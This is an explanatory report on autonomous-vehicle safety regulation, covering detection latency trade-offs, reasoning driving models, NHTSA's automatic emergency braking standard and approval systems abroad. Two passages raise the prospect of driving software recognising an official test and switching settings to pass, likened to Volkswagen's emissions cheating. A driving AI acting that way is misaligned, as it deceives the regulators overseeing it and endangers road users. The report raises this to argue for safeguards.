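Researchers traditionally tested an object detector by letting it finish with each video frame before showing it the next, so slowness did not lower its score. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) kept the video running and, at each frame, compared the detector's most recent finished output, however old, with the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. They used 24 clips of city driving, filmed at 30 frames a second, and the standard average precision score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects,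 misplaces them or reports objects that are not there.

A highly accurate detector that needed 700 milliseconds per frame scored 38.0 under the traditional method but 6.2 with the video running. A detector that took 31 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the camera, scored 6.0 with the video running because it missed so many objects. The best detector on this test took 57 milliseconds and scored 12.0. Li and colleagues call this the "sweet spot" between speed and accuracy.

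Adding software that predicted where each object would have moved during the delay, along with other adjustments, then raised the score to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics processors raised it only to 20.3. That result supports the claim that the trade-off is inherent, because the extra processors recovered little of the accuracy lost to the delay.

The score works well for comparing detectors but would make a poor legal limit. It depends on the hardware, so a regulator would need results from the computer installed in the car. It also gives a parked car on the far side of the road as much weight as one about to pull out. The best detector scored only 1.0 on small objects, such as distant pedestrians, against 24.3 on large ones, a serious weakness that the overall score doesn't show.

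Later researchers trained detectors to predict the next frame. *DaDe* (2022) warns that such a detector can fail when processing runs late, because it predicts only one frame ahead. A good laboratory score may therefore depend on a steady processing delay that a busy car computer cannot maintain.

### Deadlines that change with the scene

The adjustable trade-off between speed and accuracy that Cooper and Levy describe already exists in research software. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) built a runtime, the software that schedules a program's parts, that adjusts deadlines to the surroundings. To show why this might help, they tested two detectors using a real car and a dummy pedestrian. The accurate detector could detect the dummy from 72 metres away, and the fast one from only 40 metres.

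At 7 metres per second (16 mph), the car needed 7.7 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 metres with the accurate one, so only the fast detector would save a pedestrian who stepped out 10 metres ahead. At 17 metres per second (38 mph), the car needed 43.4 metres with the fast detector, but that detector could detect people only up to 40 metres away. With the accurate detector, the car would need about 52 metres, well within its 72-metre detection range. A rule requiring the shortest possible delay would therefore make the car more dangerous at the higher speed, because it would rule out the slower, more accurate detector.

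In the runtime, a policy estimates the car's stopping distance and how close other road users are. It sets an overall deadline and divides it among the components. Each component runs the most accurate version that should finish in time. If it still overruns, a handler quickly supplies a substitute, such as the previous plan adjusted for the car's new position. After several overruns, the car can brake or pull over.

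Gog and colleagues tested this over 50 kilometres of deliberately difficult simulated driving. A fixed schedule based on worst-case times led to 78 collisions, and starting each component as soon as its inputs arrived led to 36. The best fixed deadline led to 34, and changing deadlines led to 25. Most of the improvement came from giving up the worst-case schedule, which had made the software use poorer methods than it usually had time for. Changing the deadlines prevented another nine collisions, a useful but much smaller gain that may not carry over to real roads. The policy can't shorten a deadline for a hazard that the sensors have not yet detected.

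### Driving models that reason in words

Many newer research systems replace the chain of separate programs with a single vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, often generates written reasoning, and produces a path for the car. Developers hope the reasoning will help with unusual situations, but generating it takes time. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), safety-critical use requires a response time below 50 milliseconds, which these models had not met.

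Several papers report how long such models take. *MindDrive* (2025) and *AutoMoT* (2026) each introduce a new model and compare it with earlier ones. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes GroundAct, whose extra reasoning steps raised the average time from 0.88 to 1.10 seconds. In *FlashDrive* (2026), Li, Liang and colleagues sped up Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters. The teams used different and often very powerful processors, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

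| Model | Time per decision | Distance covered at 40 mph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 7,683 ms | 137 metres | *AutoMoT* |
| Orion | about 1,106 ms | 20 metres | *MindDrive* |
| GroundAct | 1,100 ms | 20 metres | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 13 metres | Li, Liang and colleagues |
| MindDrive | about 540 ms | 10 metres | *MindDrive* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 151 ms | 2.7 metres | Li, Liang and colleagues |
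| AutoMoT, reasoning at every step | 117 ms | 2.1 metres | *AutoMoT* |
| AutoMoT, reasoning less often | 37 ms | 0.7 metres | *AutoMoT* |

In the earlier example, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph if the delay were 717 milliseconds. A delay of 151 milliseconds would leave a quarter of a second for the sensors, the brakes and everything else.

FlashDrive achieved most of its speed gain by removing unnecessary computation. The model had already processed three-quarters of the images in each calculation, so the software reused those results. It also drafted several words of reasoning at a time and skipped steps that barely changed the planned path. Accuracy fell only slightly, with the best of six predicted paths averaging 8 centimetres further from the path the car took. A manufacturer that attributes a slow reaction to the trade-off between speed and accuracy may therefore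 just have inefficient software, and a regulator could check by comparing it with similar systems.

AutoMoT reaches its 37 milliseconds by updating its reasoning less often than its actions, so that figure may not be the response time the survey asked for. A new steering command may be based on reasoning from before the pedestrian appeared. Regulators would need to know how old that reasoning is as well as how long the command took to produce.

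General-purpose models are far slower. *DrivingBench* (2026) put several of them in control of a real Toyota Corolla, which kept rolling while they worked. The median time to a new motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Fable's stop-and-go driving also slowed its steering, because the steering wheel took about twice as long to turn when the car was stopped as when it was rolling.

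The closest thing so far to the tool Cooper and colleagues asked for comes from Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*. They first measure the speed and driving quality of one model at several levels of computing effort, and discard any level that another beats on both. While the car is driving, the software tracks how much slower than normal its computer is running. Before each decision it picks the best level that satisfies

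L × (μ + κ × σ) ≤ deadline

where L is the level's normal running time, μ is the recent average slowdown, σ is how much that slowdown has been varying and κ sets the safety margin. Suppose the deadline is 130 milliseconds, the computer is running 20% slow (μ = 1.2), σ is 0.1 and κ is 2. A level that normally takes 100 milliseconds could then need 140, so the software rejects it. One that normally takes 80 could need 112, so it passes.

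Pei and colleagues tested this method on 4,966 recorded scenes and gave no credit for answers that came after the deadline. With a limit of 130 milliseconds, the method scored 76.71, against 63.03 for the best alternative that fixed the level in advance. The results show that engineers can measure a speed-accuracy curve that the car can then use while driving. But the quality score combines collisions, progress, comfort and other factors in one number, so a regulator could not use it to tell how many needless stops the car makes for each pedestrian it saves.

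### A profile for regulators

A regulator could ask for a trade-off profile, a short set of measurements for each software version, with the following entries.

| Entry | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | Time from a hazard becoming visible until the brakes act: the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and the longest time, by speed, light and weather |
| Detection | Share of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles detected within 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 second, by distance and conditions |
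| False alarms | Needless hard stops per 10,000 miles in the same conditions |
| Age of data | The oldest readings and reasoning on which the car may act, and the largest time gap between sensors |
| Missed deadlines | How often they occur, how many can occur in a row, what the car does next and how long that takes |
| Settings | Which setting applies where, and what makes it change |
| Test record | Software version, onboard computer, number of runs and choice of scenarios |

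The company would have to measure detection and false alarms with the same software and settings. Otherwise it could report quick reactions from a setting that responds to weak evidence and few needless stops from a setting that requires stronger evidence.

The slowest reactions deserve the most attention. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 40 mph starts braking within 0.3 seconds in half of its tests and within 0.4 seconds in 99% of them, but takes 0.9 seconds in one test out of 1,000. Its average reaction time would look excellent, but in that one test it would still be moving at 25 mph when it hit a pedestrian who had been 30 metres ahead. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that such delays occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 independent tests without one. Running that many tests is easy in a simulator connected to the car's real computer, but very slow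 on a track.

Before deployment, a regulator could use the profile to set separate limits on late reactions and needless stops for each kind of road. After a crash, it could compare the car's reaction time with the profile, provided the car records the necessary timings, which takes some computing power. A reaction of 0.9 seconds in one crash could be bad luck, but if it happened in three crashes out of five, either the profile was wrong or the software behaved differently on real roads.

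### What a profile could miss

An average can hide rare but long delays. *DriveMind* (2025) reports an average of 38.81 milliseconds per step for a simulated driving system and describes this as close to real time. About 99 steps in 100 took roughly 9 milliseconds, but the other one used a large model and took almost 3 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph would travel 53 metres. If the car had to wait for the model's answer, it would spend more than three-quarters of its driving time in those slow steps.

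Percentiles would reveal that problem only if the company tests the conditions in which it arises. Gog and colleagues found that in data from Baidu's Apollo cars, the 99th-percentile delay in perception was 3.3 times the average, partly because scenes with more traffic lights took longer to process. Measuring each condition separately requires many more tests. Five speed ranges, four kinds of weather, day and night, and six kinds of road user make 240 combinations, so testing each one 3,000 times would take 720,000 tests. A company can run that many in simulation, but nobody can list every condition that matters.

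Like a record of test miles, a profile can go out of date with each software update. The company can easily renew most of the entries by rerunning the same simulated tests before each release. Needless stops are harder to measure in simulation. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 miles without a needless stop to show that they occur less than once every 10,000 miles. A company with a large fleet could collect those miles in a day or less by running the new version in the background, without control of the car, and recording when it would have braked. A regulator might then require a new profile for every update that changes perception, planning or the onboard computer, and only a declaration for other updates.

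Manufacturers may also object that a profile would reveal trade secrets. This objection is not very convincing for the entries on reaction time and false alarms, since a competitor could observe both by hiring a robotaxi and a test track. The entries on settings and fallbacks reveal more about the design, so a regulator could receive those in confidence and publish only the results for each type of road. The public needs these results to judge the choice between late stops and needless ones.

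A more serious worry is that companies could cheat on the tests. Cooper and Levy recall that Volkswagen's software misrepresented its diesel cars' emissions for years before this was discovered in 2015. Driving software could similarly recognise a standard test and switch to a faster setting. Regulators would need to vary the tests without notice and compare the results with records from ordinary driving, so a profile measured only by the company would be worth much less.

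Finally, many failures have little to do with timing. A car's software may recognise a school bus at once but not include the requirement to stop for it, or it may follow an outdated map into a closed road. More time would not help in either case, and both cars could have excellent profiles. Cooper and colleagues accept that regulators also need other tools, including ones for hardware faults and for explaining a model's decisions. The profile is most useful for hazards that the car can recognise but might recognise too late, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another car running a red light.

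## Writing a safety standard that can be tested

A limit on reaction time or needless braking has no legal force until a regulator writes it into a standard. To write one, NHTSA must name a hazard, choose what to measure, write a test, decide what counts as a pass, compare costs with benefits and set a date by which new vehicles must comply. Its standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, shows how this works for a decision that a computer must make in about a second.

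Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. NHTSA issued its AEB standard in May 2024. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and in November 2026 the agency proposed giving them until September 2031.

### What the law demands of a standard

Under the Safety Act, a standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. Two court cases about airbags did much to settle what those words mean.

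In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a standard that required cars to protect people in a crash even if they had not fastened a seat belt. The carmakers argued that airbags were not ready. The federal appeals court ruled that the requirement for standards to be "practicable" does not limit NHTSA to technology already on the market, so the agency may set a standard that forces companies to develop something new. But the court sent the standard back because NHTSA's specification allowed the crash-test dummy's neck to be stiff or flexible. This changed the forces on the dummy's head, so the same car could pass with one dummy and fail with another. The court held that an objective test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must come from instruments, not opinion.

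A rule that a car travelling at 37 mph must not touch a specified dummy could pass that test, but a rule that cars must "respond promptly to pedestrians" clearly would not.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a later version of the same standard, which let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. NHTSA cancelled it in 1981, before it took effect. Nearly all carmakers had chosen automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency no longer believed the standard would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. The agency had not considered simply requiring airbags, and it had little evidence that owners would leave the belts detached. NHTSA may weigh costs when deciding whether a standard is needed, but it has to explain a decision to withdraw one as carefully as a decision to issue one. The ruling still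 matters for FMVSS 127, which the agency now wants to change.

### Naming the hazard

The final rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), starts with data on rear-end crashes and pedestrian deaths. In 2019, light vehicles were involved in nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes, which led to 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. That year, 6,272 pedestrians died, up from 4,302 in 2010. The front of a light vehicle struck about two-thirds of them, and 77% of those deaths happened in the dark.

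Most new cars already had some form of AEB. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised in 2016 to fit it, and *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety research institute IIHS, reports that they have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But the promise covered only low speeds, and most of the deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph. NHTSA also includes AEB tests in the safety ratings it publishes for car buyers, but about 35% of new vehicles still did not meet them. When the agency relied on ratings to promote electronic stability control and better rear visibility, only about 70% of vehicles had them. These gaps are a good argument for a binding rule, particularly to protect pedestrians, who don't choose the cars that might hit them.

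Congress had reached the same conclusion and in 2021 passed a law ordering NHTSA to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. The law mentioned vehicles and objects ahead, and NHTSA used its general powers to add pedestrians. The agency did not add tests for cyclists or wheelchair users, although safety groups asked for them.

### Writing the tests

The car drives towards a dummy vehicle or dummy pedestrian on a test track. The table converts the rule's speeds from kilometres per hour.

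| Situation | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle stopped ahead | 6–50 mph, or 43–62 mph with the driver braking gently | Daylight |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 25–50 mph, or 43–62 mph with the driver braking gently | Daylight |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 31 or 50 mph, following 12–40 metres behind | Daylight |
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 6–37 mph | Daylight and dark |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles | 6–31 mph | Daylight |
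| Pedestrian stands in the road | 6–34 mph | Daylight and dark |
| Pedestrian walks along the road ahead | 6–40 mph | Daylight and dark |

The car must also not brake by more than a set amount in two harmless situations: when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and when it passes between two parked vehicles.

Much of the rule addresses the problem raised by the dummy's neck in the Chrysler case. A pedestrian dummy that reflects radar too strongly would be easier to detect than a person, so NHTSA specifies its reflectivity. The agency changed the measurement method to average readings from three heights instead of using only one. The rule also defines the start of braking in the pedestrian tests as the moment when the automatic system slows the car at 0.15 g (about 1.5 metres per second squared). For the collision warning, testers measure the sound and light inside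 the cabin rather than the electronic signal that triggers them.

Small differences in test conditions can change the result. A car that enters a 50 mph test at 51 mph needs about 1.4 metres more to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which could turn a near miss into a collision. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to clarify how far the test speed may vary.

A well-specified test can still give mixed results, because the software may behave differently from one run to the next. In 2023 NHTSA tested six recent models, usually five times in each situation. At 31 mph, a BMW iX stopped short of a stationary vehicle in four runs and hit it at almost full speed in the other. A car that fails one run in five still has a 33% chance of passing five in a row, so a short series of tests can miss a serious fault.

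The models also had different weaknesses. A Toyota Corolla avoided the stationary vehicle at every speed up to 50 mph but hit a braking vehicle in three of five runs at that speed. The BMW never hit the braking vehicle. A standard with only one of these tests would have ranked the two cars wrongly for the other hazard.

### Setting the pass line

To pass, the car must not touch the dummy. Most carmakers wanted a softer requirement, such as no contact at lower speeds and a large enough reduction in speed at higher ones. They argued that a ban on any contact would make cars brake too early, cause more false alarms and take control away from the driver. The suppliers Luminar and Adasky, which developed advanced sensors and stood to gain from a strict rule, said current technology could meet the no-contact requirement, while the large parts makers ZF and Aptiv called it impracticable.

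Physics provides only limited support for the carmakers' argument about early braking. Suppose a rule allowed a car travelling at 40 mph to hit the dummy at up to 10 mph. To avoid contact altogether, the car would need to start braking only 1.4 metres, or 0.08 seconds, sooner. Requiring the software to brake that much earlier is unlikely to produce many more false alarms.

The requirement to pass every run is harder to meet. A car that avoids contact in 99% of runs has about a 40% chance of hitting the dummy at least once in 50. To have a 95% chance of passing all 50, it can fail only about once in 1,000 runs. A manufacturer would therefore aim to stop well short of the dummy, and that margin could require much earlier braking than the 0.08-second figure implies.

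### Comparing costs and benefits

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It expected most cars to need only better software, at a cost of $282 million a year. After manufacturers objected that some cars would need new equipment, it added $72 million to fit 5% of vehicles with a radar as a second sensor. The total of $354 million is roughly $24 per new vehicle if Americans buy 15 million a year.

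The agency valued the benefits at between $6.2 billion and $7.6 billion, depending on how heavily it discounted future benefits. The cost per life saved, with injuries converted into an equivalent number of lives, came to between $550,000 and $680,000. The Department of Transportation considers it worthwhile to spend up to $11.6 million to save one life.

The benefits would exceed the costs even if the equipment estimate were much too low. If every vehicle needed the extra radar, the equipment cost would be 20 times higher, about $1.4 billion, and the total cost would be $1.7 billion. This is still less than a third of the lowest estimate of the benefits.

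The weaker part of the calculation is the assumption that manufacturers can meet the standard without causing many needless stops. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, John Bozzella, who leads the carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and would not really improve safety. Two false-alarm tests on a track are not enough to settle that dispute.

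### Choosing a compliance date

Under the Chrysler case, the standard could be practicable even though most vehicles did not yet meet it, as long as manufacturers had enough time. NHTSA first proposed allowing three years for most requirements and four for some pedestrian tests. Manufacturers wanted up to eight years so that they could make the changes during normal redesigns. The final rule gave them about five, until September 1, 2029, and gave small manufacturers another year. It also dropped the earlier deadline for the easier requirements, so that each manufacturer would have a single deadline for all of them.

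Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, but its November 2024 revision changed little. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The new administration then requested a pause in the case while it reviewed the rule, and Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the case was still on hold.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main date to September 1, 2031, and the date for small manufacturers to September 1, 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its formal publication. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is worded as if the change had already happened. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Magnus White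 and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would write the 2029 date into law.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests found that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. These results matter because a deadline that most good systems cannot meet might lead companies to release badly tested software.

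But the delay could result in up to about 720 more deaths, because two more years of vehicles would be built without the standard. This is based on the 2024 estimate, which appears to cover the lives that one year's new vehicles would save while in use. The real number would be lower if many manufacturers complied early, or if they could not have met the standard in time anyway.

The State Farm decision gives opponents of the delay a reasonable argument. If the difficulty lies in high speeds and low light, NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for lower-speed daylight tests and postpone only the others. It proposed such a phased schedule in 2023, so it should have to explain why one would not work now.

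Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found it "confounding" that the government would delay AEB while speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The comparison is not entirely fair, because a robotaxi can carry far more expensive sensors than a family car, but it does raise the question of what the government will require robotaxis to do.

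### What the standard leaves to the manufacturer

The tests in FMVSS 127 imply a limit on reaction time, although the standard does not state one. In one test, the car follows 12 metres behind another vehicle at 50 mph, and the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 0.5 g, or 4.9 metres per second squared. If the car takes t seconds to start braking, it gains ½ × 4.9 × t² metres on the vehicle ahead and is then travelling 4.9 × t metres per second faster. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it loses that extra speed at 2.1 metres per second squared and gains a further (4.9 × t)² ÷ (2 × 2.1) metres. The total, about 8.2 × t² metres, must be less than 12 metres to avoid a collision, so the car has to start braking within about 1.2 seconds.

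A car with better brakes and tyres that can slow at 9 metres per second squared has 1.5 seconds. Testing the result lets the manufacturer choose between faster software and stronger braking, without NHTSA having to know anything about the software. A direct limit on computing time would soon be out of date, and the earlier experiments with two detectors showed that the fastest software is not always the safest.

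The standard limits needless braking much less tightly than it limits failures to brake. A manufacturer that has trouble passing the pedestrian tests can make its software brake on weaker evidence. The car will then stop more often for shadows and plastic bags, but it will still comply as long as it doesn't brake for the steel plate or the parked vehicles in the two false-alarm tests. NHTSA considered replacing these two tests by asking manufacturers to document their design process or store data about braking events, but it kept them. A requirement to report needless stops per 10,000 miles, as in the trade-off profile, would cover much more of the problem. NHTSA may still add such a requirement, since its November proposal asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

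The standard also sets few requirements outside the test speeds. AEB must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, but the car has to avoid a collision only in the tests, which stop at 62 mph for vehicles and 40 mph for pedestrians. By NHTSA's figures for 2019, about half of the pedestrians killed by the fronts of light vehicles died on roads with speed limits of 40 mph or less. About a quarter died on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, where the standard requires no automatic braking for pedestrians when a car is travelling at the limit.

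### New rules for automated vehicles

FMVSS 127 will also apply to automated cars. The robotaxi developer Zoox asked for an exemption, arguing that an automated car has other ways to avoid a collision and that an emergency braking standard could limit those options. NHTSA refused because it expected automated cars to be able to pass the tests. It postponed deciding whether a car without a driver needs a collision warning.

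But the tests cover only a small part of driving, so a robotaxi could pass them all and still turn into the path of oncoming traffic. In 2026 NHTSA worked on several other rules for automated vehicles, which do very different things.

| Rule | Stage | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes (FMVSS 135) | Proposed in June 2026 | Remove the need for a brake pedal or hand control in vehicles that no human will ever drive |
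| Lighting (FMVSS 108) | Proposed in October 2026 | Set equipment specifications for automated vehicles, including cyan lights |
| ADS Performance Assessment | First notice planned for October 2026 | Ask how to test the way automated vehicles drive |

The June proposal would remove the manual brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles. The car would still have to stop within the same distance, but testers would command the brakes in some other way. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) notes that this ensures only that the car can stop when its software commands it to. It doesn't ensure that the software will give that command in time. Vehicles that keep manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements. Popa (2026) points out in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*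 that the change would help Zoox and Tesla, which have built vehicles without the usual controls.

The lighting proposal is also about equipment. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) questions whom the changes are meant to benefit. Cyan lights could help other road users recognise an automated car but would not improve its driving.

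Only the ADS Performance Assessment could lead to requirements for driving itself. The federal rulemaking agenda, overseen by the White House budget office (OMB), describes tests of behavioural competencies that must be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It also includes plans for measures to predict and track safety for each competency. NHTSA planned to start by publishing a notice in October 2026 asking the public for ideas, but the notice does not appear to have come out by early December. The agenda classes the project as deregulatory even though it could add requirements, apparently because NHTSA hopes that a single national approach will replace differing state rules.

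Morrison told Bloomberg, in an interview that Claims Journal republished, that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The court demanded something close to this in the Chrysler case. A company can design for a clear requirement, and a regulator can enforce it without a long argument about whether the software drove reasonably.

A testable standard works best for behaviour that testers can stage and measure. They can park a school bus with its lights flashing and check that the car stops. It is harder to write an objective test for staying out of the way at a fire. Morrison has told companies to fix the problem of cars getting in the way, and NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) also raises it on behalf of city transport officials. Testers could measure whether the car moves within 30 seconds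 of a firefighter's signal, but every fire scene is different, and in some the safest thing is to stay still.

Morrison wants to finish the requirements before the presidential term ends in January 2029, which would be very fast for NHTSA. The agency had been testing AEB systems since 2010 and had a draft pedestrian test by 2019, but it still took two and a half years after Congress passed the law to issue the final rule. Under the latest proposal, manufacturers would not have to comply until ten years after that law passed. Tests for all ordinary driving are a much larger job, so a first rule would probably have to cover only a few competencies.

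### How standards fail

A company may design its product to pass the test and neglect everything else. An AEB system trained mainly on adults on foot could do very well in the tests but miss a person in a wheelchair. NHTSA can reduce this problem without giving up objectivity, because the Chrysler decision requires the same result only under the same conditions, and the agency can choose among many conditions. FMVSS 127 lets testers pick any speed within most of its ranges and any following distance between 12 and 40 metres, so a manufacturer has to prepare for all of them. But manufacturers know the list of test situations in advance, and NHTSA can extend it only through another rulemaking.

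Cheating is worse, because the product behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds, then turned on their full pollution controls. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency had certified the cars before they went on sale, so government approval does not prevent this kind of cheating if it relies on a predictable test.

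Driving software could recognise a test even more easily, for example by detecting a standard dummy on an empty track. Comparing test results with ordinary driving is the most valuable of the safeguards suggested earlier, because it would also reveal when an honest manufacturer's tests were unrepresentative.

Standards also go out of date. The brake pedal requirement made sense for decades but became an obstacle to cars with no driver. Requirements that specify equipment are particularly prone to this, while a required stopping distance remains useful whoever or whatever applies the brakes. Even a performance standard can become too weak. If most cars could reliably avoid pedestrians at 50 mph by 2035, a test that ends at 40 mph would no longer push manufacturers to improve.

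A vehicle that violates a standard may still reach the road, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Tesla began offering rides in its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation the next day into whether the vehicle complied with federal standards. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedals. NHTSA had proposed dropping the pedal requirement less than three months earlier, but a proposal does not exempt manufacturers from the existing rule.

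The investigation does not mean that Tesla broke the law. Morrison had said in July that federal standards do not directly require a steering wheel, although some refer to one. But the agency asked about visibly missing equipment only after dozens of the cars were on city streets. A fault in the driving software would be much harder to notice.

If NHTSA found that the Cybercab did not meet the standard, a software update, the usual quick remedy for an automated car, would not be enough because the car would need a brake pedal. Tesla would have to change the vehicles, take them off the road or obtain some form of exemption, unless the agency changed the standard first. An approval system would have forced Tesla and NHTSA to settle whether the car complied before it carried passengers.

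## Requiring approval before deployment

An approval system puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Suppose a company's robotaxis brake late three times during testing and its engineers can't explain why. Under self-certification, the company could still start carrying passengers in many US states, and NHTSA would need evidence of a defect to stop it. Where the law requires approval, the company would have to satisfy the government first, and the government would have good reason to refuse approval while the late braking remained unexplained.

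### Approval in the EU, the UN system, Britain and California

Carmakers in the European Union need type approval for ordinary cars. A national authority examines the design and tests sample vehicles, and the other member countries accept its decision. Regulation 2022/1426 extended this requirement to driverless vehicles. The manufacturer describes the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in (its operational design domain), its safety analysis and its test results. The authority, or a testing company it has appointed, checks these documents, audits how the manufacturer manages safety and runs its own tests.

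The EU allows only 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. In its 2022 *Commission Implementing Regulation*, the European Commission planned to have rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. It has so far lifted the cap only for cars that park themselves, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect in March. These cars may drive themselves at no more than 30 km/h (19 mph). The approval authority sets the pass mark and can add test scenarios, so a manufacturer can't prepare only for a published list. This discretion gives manufacturers less certainty than US courts require of a federal standard.

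A new UN regulation would bring approval of automated driving to many more countries. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on July 30, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not a member.

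Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation to type approval. To pass its "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Transport Secretary decides whether a vehicle passes, guided by safety principles that must be written with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

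The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles, such as responding to hazards in good time and interacting safely with emergency services. It rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because small British trials could not produce enough data to show whether a car met it. Officials would instead test cars for careful and competent behaviour. They can do this now, but a car that behaves correctly in a test might still fail to do so one time in 50.

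The Act also gives the government powers over vehicles in use. The company that obtained the authorisation remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can demand data, order corrections, impose fines and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Transport Secretary must also publish an annual report on the safety of the whole fleet. Most of this has not started yet. The consultation closed in September, and CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

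Large robotaxi fleets already operate under permits in California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules in April 2026. A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash would show only that the cars crash less often than about once every 33,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, so the mileage requirement can only screen out very poor systems.

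The more demanding requirement is a safety case. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can have outside experts review it and must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If problems appear later, the DMV can shrink the fleet, restrict its hours or keep it off the road in bad weather. It can also immediately suspend the permit for cars with an open recall of their driving system.

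| System | Who decides | What the company must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National approval authority | The system meets the technical requirements and poses no unreasonable risk | In force, with a cap of 1,500 per type a year except for automated parking |
| UN | National approval authority | It is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 unless enough countries object |
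| Britain | Transport Secretary | It can drive safely and legally without human monitoring | Full system expected in the second half of 2027 |
| California | State DMV | It poses no unreasonable risk | In force, with some provisions phased in during 2026 |

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and evidence for each step of the argument. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars, when driving on city streets at up to 40 mph, have an acceptably low risk of hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road. It might argue that the cars detect pedestrians early, brake promptly and slow down where parked vehicles block the view. The evidence could include track tests, simulations and records from road testing.

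The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, first published in 2020. It lists topics that the company must address or explain leaving out, rather than specifying, for example, how quickly a car must brake. It also requires an independent assessment. Philip Koopman, who led the original drafting, has since criticised the way safety standards, including UL 4600, define safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case determines what counts as acceptable. The company therefore sets its own target. A government that has to approve the case can reject a weak target, but under self-certification nobody else has to agree to it.

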